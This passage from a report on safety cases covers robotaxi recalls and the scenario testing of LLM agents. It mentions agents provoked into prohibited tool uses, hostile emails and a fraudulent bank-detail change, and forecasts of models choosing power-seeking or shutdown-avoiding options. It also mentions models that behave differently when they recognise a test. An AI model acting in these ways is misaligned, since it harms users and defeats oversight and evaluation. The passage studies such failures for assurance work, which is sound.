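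Even if the update helped, the continuing incidents weaken premise 2, that results on tested cases hold for untested cases of the same class. Waymo installed the fix only after what it calls successful validation, so the updated system had passed some tests. Its cars then drove past more stopped buses in traffic. The January case shows that at least one of these incidents was not caused by the driving software alone, and NHTSA has not yet determined how many were.

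### Construction zones and closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events, on three dates in spring 2026, in which the company's cars drove into freeway construction zones. Roadworks are part of the standard six-layer description of an ODD, so any catalog for freeway driving should include them.

On April 11 and 19, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the system may have failed to recognize the construction zone, prioritized avoiding another hazard, or both. Testing the perception system alone would not expose a fault in how the system sets priorities.

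Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure on the same night are likely to make the same mistake. Because the events are clustered in this way, the 13 entries are closer to three independent observations than to 13, and a failure rate calculated from them would be less certain than one based on 13 independent events. A single gap in testing is also more dangerous for a fleet than for human drivers, who may each misread a confusing row of cones but do not all share the same software.

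Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help. It started installing the update on June 16 and began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that cars again entered closed freeway lanes, eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. If these were the first such events since the June update, the fleet had driven on freeways for about 14 weeks without one, and a developer could have concluded in September that the repair had worked.

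California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permits on November 11 for two reasons. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and in a separate incident, a car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order covers commercial service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*) and stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all its other markets.

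Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, cites a press report that gives 3,871, the same number as in the June recall. Waymo kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy while it developed a final one for the closed lanes.

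Whether the autumn events repeated the spring failure depends on how broadly the scenario classes are defined. Waymo filed a new recall, while the California regulator described the incursions as recurring. If the class is "freeway construction zone", the cars failed again in a class that Waymo had repaired and presumably tested, which counts against premise 2. If the classes are as narrow as "ramp closed by a sign" and "lane closed by cones with a gap between them", each new arrangement could count as a missing scenario, which counts against premise 1. A developer who adds a narrower class after every failure can always say that the old tests were sound, but will have no reason to expect the cars to handle the next arrangement of cones safely.

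### Police directions and flooded roads

The second November recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers directed them by hand. Rivers reports that a software update had fixed this before Waymo filed the recall. Police directing traffic is a familiar situation, but officers' gestures, clothing and positions vary so much that handling a few examples correctly is weak evidence that a car will handle others. The right response also depends on who is gesturing, as in Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign.

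The Waymo car's attempt to pass police on Highway 280 is harder to classify. The officers were carrying out a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow all the lanes behind them, and Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake them. A catalog built mainly from recordings of ordinary traffic might not include a traffic break, so this is the most plausible catalog gap among the cases here. However, highway police use the maneuver deliberately and could describe it to any developer who asked.

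The flood case led to a different kind of repair. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but wrongly kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 systems. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

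That remedy narrows the ODD, as does withdrawing from freeways, so the coverage argument has to cover fewer conditions. Narrowing the ODD works only if the company can tell in advance where the excluded conditions will occur. The company can map a road that often floods, or a planned closure if the road authority announces it, but it can't map in advance where a police officer will step into an intersection after a crash.

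Some incidents may not be failures. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A person emerging from behind a vehicle is an obvious scenario to list, but even the careful human driver used as the UN benchmark might have been unable to stop. The collision counts against a premise of a coverage argument only if a careful driver would have avoided it, for example by passing the school more slowly.

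### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

Tesla describes its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) as end to end, so its record should be more relevant to learned driving models than Waymo's. However, most cars with FSD are supervised, which means a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla also has a much smaller number of Robotaxis, in which an automated driving system does the driving.

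In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD after reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and driving against the direction of traffic. Any scenario catalog should include red lights and lane directions, so confirmed failures would affect premise 2. The opening of the investigation shows that NHTSA considered the reports worth examining, but it doesn't establish a defect or identify which part of the system caused it.

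The reports are difficult to convert into a failure rate because a human driver supervises the software. If an attentive driver brakes before a red light, no violation occurs, and the software's error may never reach NHTSA. A violation occurs only when both the software and the driver fail to prevent it, so the number of incidents measures the two together and would understate how often the software makes a mistake.

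Crash reports can be even less specific. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records of three deaths in which one of the two systems was reported as engaged. Autopilot is Tesla's older and more limited driver-assistance system, so the three crashes cannot simply be added to a count for FSD. A system can also be engaged in a crash it did not cause.

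NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns the driverless use of an estimated 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis. A member of the public petitioned the agency in September 2026, alleging that the cars speed in school zones, and supplied three video links. NHTSA opened a file on October 9 to decide whether to grant the petition. The file lists no crashes, and NHTSA has not yet opened a defect investigation into the allegation.

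### Which premises the failures affect

A failure on the road does not by itself refute a coverage argument, because a safety case is meant to show that the risk is acceptable, not that failures never happen. The recalls are stronger evidence than single incidents because Waymo itself decided that these behaviors were safety defects.

The table sorts the cases by premise. Outsiders can't check Waymo's or Tesla's own catalogs, so "listed in advance" means that traffic law or common descriptions of an ODD already include the situation. The entries for premise 2 assume that the developer had tested its system on that class of scenario and that the system had passed. If not, the fault lies in the developer's coverage of the catalog.

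| Case | Listed in advance? | Repaired or recurring? | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars passing school buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Updated in November 2025, but incidents continued | 5, because an update caused the failure |
| Waymo cars passing school buses after the update | Yes | Recurring; causes under investigation | 2, and 4 in the case with the remote assistant |
| Waymo cars on flooded roads | Yes | Cars kept away while Waymo developed a final remedy | 2 |
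| Waymo cars in freeway construction zones and closed lanes | Yes | Updated in June 2026, recurred in autumn; cars kept off freeways | 2, or 1 if the classes are narrow |
| Waymo cars and police hand signals | Yes | Update installed before the recall | 2 |
| Waymo car passing a police traffic break | Perhaps not | Freeway driving stopped | 1 or 2 |
| Child hit in Santa Monica | Yes | Under investigation | None established |
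| Traffic violations with supervised FSD | Yes | Under investigation when reported | 2, if confirmed |
| Tesla Robotaxis speeding in school zones | Yes | Allegation only | 2, if confirmed |

Nearly all of these situations were easy to list, so adding more scenario types to a catalog would have done little to prevent the failures. Testing more variations within each type, running each test longer and repeating the tests after every update would have been more likely to prevent them.

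However, the filings are a poor way to find failures outside a catalog. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, which is a specific offense, so someone is likely to notice and report it. If a light haze makes a car detect a cyclist half a second late but no crash follows, the car may have broken no law, and no one may record or report the delay. The lack of strange situations in the table is therefore only weak evidence against the heavy-tail argument. The table also contains no rates, so it can't show whether these cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

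### What Waymo's failures can show about end-to-end learning

In its recall reports, Waymo describes distinguishable functions for predicting other road users, yielding to priority vehicles, recognizing construction zones and ranking hazards, along with maps and remote assistance. Because these functions can be distinguished, Waymo could report that the school-bus failure happened when a change in prediction activated an unsuitable rule for priority vehicles. But Waymo does not say in these reports which functions are learned or whether it trains them together. The separate names don't rule out an end-to-end model, since end-to-end models such as UniAD also have identifiable parts for detection and prediction.

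The failures therefore can't be counted as failures of end-to-end learning, and they can't show that a system with clearer internal boundaries would have been safer. The school-bus case suggests that the benefit of such boundaries is limited. Engineers could name the function they had changed and the function that misbehaved, but they found the connection between the two only after cars had passed school buses on public roads.

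Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's would not isolate the effect of learning either. Waymo's recalls involve driverless cars in a limited number of cities, while most of the evidence about FSD involves supervised cars owned by customers. The companies also differ in their sensors, maps and use of remote assistance. A fair comparison would need two versions of one system, one trained as a whole and the other in separate parts, driving the same roads with the same supervision.

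## What a scenario is for an LLM agent

Developers of an LLM agent can write a catalog of scenarios, test the agent in each one and report coverage, just as developers of a car can. The hard part is deciding what to vary across the scenarios. On a road, speeds and gaps between vehicles are easy to measure, and physics and traffic law limit what can happen. An agent mostly receives text, which can contain almost anything.

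### Roads and text

| | Automated car | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sensor data about a physical scene | Requests, files, web pages, tool results, messages from other agents and a record of its own earlier steps |
| Limits on what can happen | Physics and the layout of the road | Tool permissions and data formats, but almost no limits on free text |
| Rules | Traffic law | Users' instructions, company policy and the law, which may conflict |
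| Description of variation | Mostly numbers, such as speed and distance | Mostly categories that the developers choose |
| Possible actions | Steering, accelerating and braking | Anything its tools allow |

Numbers have an order that wordings lack. If a driving model passes tests with gaps of 40 and 50 meters, that is some evidence about how it would do at 45 meters, which lies between them. No request lies halfway between "pay this invoice" and "make sure the supplier gets its money today". Embeddings place texts in an abstract space where those with similar meanings usually lie close together. But "pay the invoice unless it is a duplicate" and "pay the invoice even if it is a duplicate" may also lie close together, although they call for opposite actions when the invoice is a duplicate.

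History also matters more for an agent than for a car. A car's current position and speed reflect much of what it has done so far. An agent's earlier steps stay in its input, so a wrong account number from step 3 can reappear in step 30.

Developers can limit the scenarios an agent faces by removing tools, such as the one that transfers money. This is a large advantage over driving, where developers can't remove pedestrians from the road. They can also test an agent with the same tools it will use, although the model may recognize that it is in a test.

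### A payment agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads requests and invoices, looks up orders and makes payments up to a limit. It must ask a person to approve larger payments. The developers might list six dimensions.

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pay an invoice, issue a refund, correct a rejected payment, cancel a payment, change a supplier's bank details, answer a question | 6 |
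| Authority | Amount well below the limit, just below it, just above it, or no authority to pay | 4 |
| Tool failure | None, no reply before the payment, no reply after the payment, outdated data, garbled data | 5 |
| Instructions | Clear, ambiguous, in conflict with one another, in conflict with company policy | 4 |
| Hostile content | None, in an invoice, in an email, in a tool result | 4 |
| Length of task | Up to 5 steps, 6 to 20 steps, more than 20 steps | 3 |

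There are 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 5,760 combinations, some of them impossible. Running them all at one test per minute would take four days. Covering every pair of values instead takes at least 30 tests. The last few pairs can take a disproportionate share of the tests when some values exclude others. For ordinary software configurations, *SeqTG* (2026) found that two standard tools used about 40% of their tests to cover the last 10% of pairs.

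This catalog leaves out most of what the agent reads. In one combination, the agent pays an invoice and the payment tool sends the money but never replies. The agent should check whether the payment went through before trying again. It might do so after "pay this invoice" but pay twice after "make sure the supplier gets its money today", even though the catalog puts both requests in the same combination. If a request has ten places where the user could choose among three equivalent phrases, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 wordings. Testing all of them in every combination would take 647 years at one test per minute. A task of 20 steps with five possible actions at each step has about 95 trillion possible histories.

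Most of these differences probably don't matter, just as the color of another car usually doesn't. But the developers need a reason to believe this, and the catalog can't provide one. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to answer an email about an invoice using the payment link from that email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another thread, which was forwarded and possibly malicious. A catalog entry for "hostile content in an email" would not specify how many threads there are or which one contains the link.

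Existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, have similar gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 of them and found none designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves consistently when a task changes in form but not in meaning. It also found none that focused on errors that spread through a multi-step plan.

### Defining an ODD for an agent

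The most detailed attempt to adapt the ODD to agents comes from finance. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a profile for each deployed agent, with the claim that it works reliably within a stated boundary. They argue that a single ODD is not enough because agents can take a far wider range of actions than a car. Their boundary has four parts:

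- how much the agent does without human approval, in five tiers
- its ODD, which includes the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure
- the actions it may and may not take, chosen from 12 classes that range from reading data to creating other agents
- the controls around it, chosen from a list of 55

Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible use cases for the ODD, such as mortgage origination and wire repair, but call the list preliminary and the ODD an open set. Only the format can be standardized, and each institution must describe its own cases. The proposal also requires a record of which conditions, actions, consequences and safeguards have been tested, with the gaps marked. The proposal is still a working draft, and the next step is to compile profiles for real agents.

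A test can refute such a claim, for example by showing that the agent continues after leaving its ODD. Hsu and colleagues would expect a market research agent to refuse a request to handle margin calls. A car can often check its location and the speed limit against a map, but this agent must work out from the text that the request is out of scope, so its ability to recognize the boundary needs testing too.

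In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an ODD with five dimensions: physical, perceptual, contextual, governance and social. In their example, a care robot visits patients' rooms, and sensors can measure the light in a corridor. For the payment agent, authorization rules and privacy norms would matter more than light or obstacles, but they are harder to measure. Bensalem and colleagues also argue that developers can't list every way an agent could fail in advance, and that testing alone therefore can't provide enough assurance.

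In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) use an LLM agent as the tester, to look for conditions in which a vision model fails, while a statistical model estimates where further failures are likely. For a system that detects other aircraft, the agent could choose from 1,440 combinations of three times of day, four levels of cloud, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather. The method found failures faster than random search, and in a simpler experiment it worked best when the failures followed a pattern. However, people had chosen all the categories. Martin and colleagues leave a search without fixed categories to future work, and testing an agent that reads open text would require such a search.

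### What coverage of rules predicts

As with cars, developers of LLM agents have no agreed measure of scenario coverage. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), they rely on judgments specific to each project. One natural measure is to count the rules tested, since a company's policy is already a finite list. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) describes a test generator that covered every clause of 13 AI usage policies.

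In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) tested whether this kind of coverage helps find defects. A language model extracted 30 requirements from an airline's customer-service policy and wrote three scenarios for each: a routine case, an edge case, and a harmless request that looks adversarial. The resulting 90 scenarios covered every combination of requirement and scenario type. Yadav then introduced seven defects into the agent, one at a time, and counted a defect as detected if the pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant.

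The full grid detected one of the seven, an instruction to transfer every customer to a human. A set of 50 tasks written by people detected none. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A defect can lower the pass rate only through scenarios that it affects and that the agent passed before, so

largest possible drop = affected scenarios that passed before / all scenarios

Removing the tool that cancels reservations affected 12 of the 90 scenarios. The agent had passed eight of these and now failed all eight, but this could lower the overall pass rate by at most 8 / 90, or 9 points, which is below the threshold. In the tasks written by people, the agent also failed the three affected tasks it had passed before, yet total passes rose from 25 to 27 because other results changed by chance. Looking only at the affected scenarios revealed the missing tool in both sets.

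The grid was also built from an incomplete list of requirements. One defect deleted the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule, which no scenario tested because it was not among the 30 extracted requirements. Yadav used one agent model and one example of each defect, so the experiment shows that full coverage of the grid can miss serious defects, but not how often it does.

A scenario can also mention a rule without testing it. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) had three language models write 180 test suites for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. They planted faults in an agent's instructions, then compared the faults each suite should expose, based on its text, with the faults it did expose when run. The table gives the results for the suites written by Claude Sonnet 4.

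| Type of fault | Suites that should expose it | Suites that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing regulation | 87% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 75% | 63% |
| Action outside the agent's role | 45% | 32% |
| Weakness to adversarial requests | 67% | 20% |
| Wrong calculation | 20% | 38% |

The largest shortfall was for adversarial requests, where a failure could be especially damaging. In a later retest on US insurance, the prediction from the text matched the result in 54% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Two runs of the same tests agreed in 92% of cases, so random variation explains little of the mismatch. Luong and Sanyal planted five faults at a time and had no unmodified agent for comparison, so some of the exposed faults may have been ordinary errors.

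*PROBE* (2026) measures coverage as the share of 20 policies that an agent broke at least once in 50 test conversations, so 60% means that the tests exposed violations of 12 policies. This measure gives no credit for tests that only mention a rule, but a low score could mean either that the agent follows the policies or that the tests are weak.

### Coverage of tools, code and embeddings

An agent's tools and connections form a finite set, so developers can cover them completely. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) represent a multi-agent system as a graph that shows which tools each agent may and may not use, and which agents can hand work to one another. Across ten systems, their generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers. Attempts to provoke 248 prohibited uses succeeded 23 times.

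Those 23 violations are concrete failures that developers can fix. However, Kahani and Bagherzadeh state that even full coverage of the graph does not guarantee safe or correct behavior. For example, a payment agent covers its payment tool by using it once, even if it pays the wrong supplier.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines the ordinary software around the model, in particular the points where the program's next step depends on the model's output. Existing tests had tried every outcome for only 18% of the steps that depended on generated text, compared with 50% of the checks that enforce a policy.

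*AgentAssay* (2026) combines coverage of tools, sequences of actions, internal states, extreme input values and language models. The number of states has no fixed maximum, so it uses

state coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ)

where n is the number of distinct states observed and λ is the number that developers expect for this kind of agent. Coverage approaches 100% but never reaches it, and it depends heavily on λ. If the tests reach 100 states, coverage is 86% when λ is 50 and 39% when λ is 200. AgentAssay proposes that better coverage on all five measures leads to more detected faults on average, under certain assumptions about where the faults lie.

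Embedding-based measures have so far been better at predicting scores than at finding failures. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) selected 20% of the tasks from each of ten benchmarks to estimate an agent's success rate on the whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, random selection had a typical error of 3.3 percentage points. Choosing tasks that lie far apart in embedding space reduced this to 2.1 points, and spreading the selection over categories reduced it to 1.8. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, which are closer to the payment agent's work, neither method beat random selection.

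Selecting the tasks that a language model judged most difficult found more failures than selecting tasks at random. On SWE-bench Verified, 53% of the tasks judged most difficult exposed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly selected ones. But the difficult tasks gave poor estimates of the success rate. All these estimates are for the rest of the same benchmark, so they don't show how well the benchmark represents real requests.

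*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) measures a benchmark's coverage by how strongly the benchmark activates each concept in the model's internal representation. This can reveal subjects the benchmark misses, such as refunds. But a test can activate the concept of a refund without checking whether the agent refunds the right customer.

### Gaps in a list of threats

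A safety case for an advanced AI system may use a list of threats, or ways the system could cause serious harm, instead of operating scenarios. The developers choose test tasks that represent the steps of each threat, then argue that the system can't perform these tasks or that safeguards would stop it. Tests can support the claim about each listed threat, but not the premise that there is no other route to the harm.

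Suppose a safety case for the payment agent lists forged invoices, duplicate payments and emails that ask for money, and the agent handles all three correctly in tests. The agent can also edit supplier records, but nobody has listed fraudulent requests to change a supplier's bank details. An attacker sends such a request, and the agent updates the record. When a person approves the supplier's next genuine invoice, the money goes to the attacker. The conclusion that the agent won't send money to criminals is therefore false, even though every claim about a listed threat is true.

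Missing a threat is more serious than missing a rare scenario in a driving catalog. Unlisted driving scenarios add at most their total probability to the failure rate. But an attacker chooses threats deliberately, and can keep using an unlisted one once it works.

Chen and colleagues found a way to estimate how much a benchmark leaves out. They turned its unsafe cases into rules, such as a requirement to verify a recipient, and added them to the agent's instructions until the agent handled every case safely. They then had a language model generate new cases with the same tools and counted how many still led to unsafe actions. In a banking environment, the share was 7% for GPT-5, 11% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 37% for Qwen3-32B.

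The generator searched for cases that would lead to unsafe actions, so these figures are not failure rates in use. An agent may also have acted unsafely because it ignored a relevant rule, rather than because the benchmark lacked one. Still, agents that could handle everything on the list often failed on cases just outside it. The share rose as the researchers generated more cases, then leveled off. The plateau may mean that few unsafe patterns remain, or that the generator can no longer produce new kinds of cases.

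### Changes after the test

Premise 5, that the system tested is the system deployed, is hard to maintain for an agent because so many parts can change. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployment by its model version, surrounding software, tools, access rights and operating environment, among other things. If a supplier releases a new model version, the bank in their example suspends the agent's profile until the bank has repeated the tests. A new type of use, a more consequential action or the removal of an important control would also normally invalidate a profile. In their examples, a profile lasts at most one month.

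Some changes may happen without a release. An agent with memory can store a note that one supplier's invoices never need checking, then behave differently the next day. A tool run by another company can start returning data in a new format. Developers must decide which of these changes matter enough to require new tests.

Repeating the tests may not reveal the problem either. Yadav's seven defects were changes of this kind, such as a deleted rule, a renamed tool setting, or a shorter record of the conversation. Cutting the agent's policy to its first 40% affected at least 51 of the 90 scenarios but lowered the pass rate by only 2 points.

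Retesting also takes many runs because the same agent may pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. In an example from AgentAssay, developers want 95% confidence that an agent passes a scenario at least 85% of the time. If it passes 45 of 50 runs, the result is inconclusive, because the true rate could be as low as 79%. If it passes 180 of 200, the lower limit rises to just above 85%. Running each of the payment agent's 5,760 combinations 200 times would take 1.15 million runs after every important change, or 800 days at one run per minute. Running them in parallel could shorten this, but each run would still cost money.

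### The case for narrow agents

The method is more promising for an agent with few permitted actions. Hsu and colleagues describe one that reviews alerts about suspicious transactions by retail customers. It may read and analyze case data, draft a report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, freeze an account, contact a customer or file a report with the authorities. It handles only two patterns of suspicious behavior, and its profile excludes sanctions evasion, terrorist financing and other jurisdictions.

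Developers could narrow the payment agent in the same way. If it only explained failed payments and drafted corrections, with no authority to pay, the example would have two tasks and one level of authority, which leaves 480 combinations instead of 5,760. There would be as many possible wordings as before, but their worst consequences would be less severe. If software blocks every transfer the agent attempts, the developers need to show that the block works for every route the agent could use to transfer money, which is a finite list, instead of listing all the emails that might persuade it to make a transfer.

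Blocking an agent from making transfers doesn't make its drafts correct, so someone must still notice the wrong ones. Hsu and colleagues warn that people who supervise a competent system tend to approve its proposals by reflex. They therefore want evidence from approval logs, such as how long reviewers take and how often they reject a proposal. If reviewers approve everything, the agent can in effect make transfers despite the block, and the catalog must again include the consequences of a wrong payment.

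Agents with narrow permissions can also do things together that none of them could do alone. For example, one agent may retrieve account data, a second prepare a transaction and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues therefore require tests of the whole system. They also note that many financial companies now build agents on shared platforms. Stripe's platform, for example, connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. The ODD of such a platform is open by design, and Hsu and colleagues conclude that a single profile for the whole platform would be too broad to be useful.

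## How LLM agents behave across repeats, variants and recognized tests

When the payment agent from the previous section passes a test, its developers have seen one run, with one wording, in a test environment. Premise 2 requires the agent to handle repeats and rewordings of the task equally well. Premise 4 requires it to act the same way when the invoices and the money are real.

### Repeats of the same task

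An agent's results vary between runs because a language model picks its words partly at random. Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks completed in one run, which hides this variation. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a pass^8 of 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If it pays eight invoices a day, it will make at least one mistake on about one day in three. To get through 95% of days without a mistake, it would have to succeed 99.4% of the time. Showing that success rate at 95% confidence takes about 470 runs without a failure.

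The similar-looking measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost exactly 100%. This measure is useful when someone can check all the results and keep a good one, as a programmer can with code, but not for tasks like payments, where a company can't make eight and keep only the right one.

pass^k also depends on how failures are distributed. Suppose an agent averages 95% over 100 tasks. If it succeeds 95% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 66%. If it always completes 95 of the tasks and never completes the other five, its pass^8 is 95%, and running each task once is enough to find all five.

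### Variants of the same task

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency across both repeats and variants by testing 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. These are single questions answered without tools, not agent tasks. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, clause order or picture layout but require the same skill.

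Each model answered every question six times. Pass^4 is the share of possible sets of four answers that contain no mistake. If five of the six answers were right, that is five of 15 sets, or one third. The last column of the table shows the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

| Model | One answer | Four answers to the same question | Four answers to each question in a family |
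|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 98% to 96% on one answer but only 86% on whole families.

Repeating a question exposed few new failures. Gemini 4 Carbon answered the same question correctly four times in a row in 93.8% of cases. This would have been only 84% if its mistakes were spread at random, but the figure was higher because the model tended to fail the same questions repeatedly.

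Changing the question exposed more failures. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 93.8% on single questions but 80.5% on whole families, where all four answers must be correct. If the four questions in a family were interchangeable, as premise 2 assumes, it would have scored 93.8% on families too. If its results on the four questions were independent, it would have scored 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is much closer to its actual score. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions.

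Developers who can run only four tests should usually run four variants of a question once each rather than one question four times. For Gemini 4 Carbon, four runs of the same question exposed a failure about 6% of the time. One run of each variant would expose a failure in about 16% of families if failures on different variants were independent, which they nearly were.

Different models often had trouble with the same variants. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Of the 108 answers to that question, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. Asking another model to check the payment agent's work would give little protection against a failure like this.

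These figures overstate how often models fail everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly without calculators, but they didn't answer the variants or repeat any question, so the results don't show that people are more consistent.

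### Agents that use tools

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran similar tests with 15 models on two agent benchmarks. They measured what happened when they repeated a task, reworded it, made tools fail or changed details such as date formats. A rewording might replace "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan".

The study found that 24 months of new models had brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Two of the weakest areas were consistency between runs and predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The study appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't include the models in the table above.

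The overall reliability score combines several qualities, some of which matter little for safety. For example, an agent that always pays the right supplier still loses points on consistency if it sometimes checks the order before the invoice and sometimes after.

The measure for rewording, on the other hand, can miss failures of premise 2. It divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the rate on the originals:

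robustness to rewording = success rate on reworded tasks / success rate on original tasks

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks both before and after they are reworded, but ten tasks change from success to failure and ten from failure to success. The agent gets the maximum score of 1, even though it now fails one in eight of the tasks it originally passed. Developers who want to test premise 2 need to compare results task by task, as with the paired routes for driving models.

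### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Even if an agent passes 1,000 random tests, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if it handles a million daily requests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Their measure, the elicitation probability, is the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behavior. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Researchers can estimate this probability by running the request many times, or calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the model's output probabilities.

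Most of the risk usually comes from a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

They estimate C and c from the ten riskiest requests in the test, then use the formula for larger n. The first two rows of the invented example below come from a test of 1,000 requests.

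| Requests (n) | Elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000, or 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464, or 10^(−2.67) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60, or 10^(−1.78) | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15, or 10^(−1.19) | Forecast |

The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 in the first row to 4 in the second. According to the formula, it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Running each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have shown no failures.

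Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

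They also forecast harmful choices. A model received 100,000 standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and answered questions with two options, one of which might help it gain power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts had an average error of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no instruction in the test sample had made the harmful option the more likely answer, which is where developers most need a forecast.

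A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety case, but it may be enough to show that a failure will appear soon after release. The forecasts also depend on several conditions:

- Requests in use must resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the kind of request, and attackers adapt their requests to the model.
- The test must contain signs of the failure. If a model fails whenever a request contains a phrase that occurs once in 50,000 requests, the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 ordinary requests may give no warning.
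- The formula must continue to hold at larger scales. The largest tests covered at most 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, while a popular model may receive billions.

Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be computed in a single calculation. An agent's failure may depend on 30 steps, so estimating the elicitation probability of that failure could require running the whole task hundreds of times.

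### Recognizing a test

A forecast from test results also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Driving simulators can violate premise 4 by imitating the road badly. A language model could behave differently if a detail irrelevant to the task, such as an obviously invented company name, leads it to treat the situation as a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

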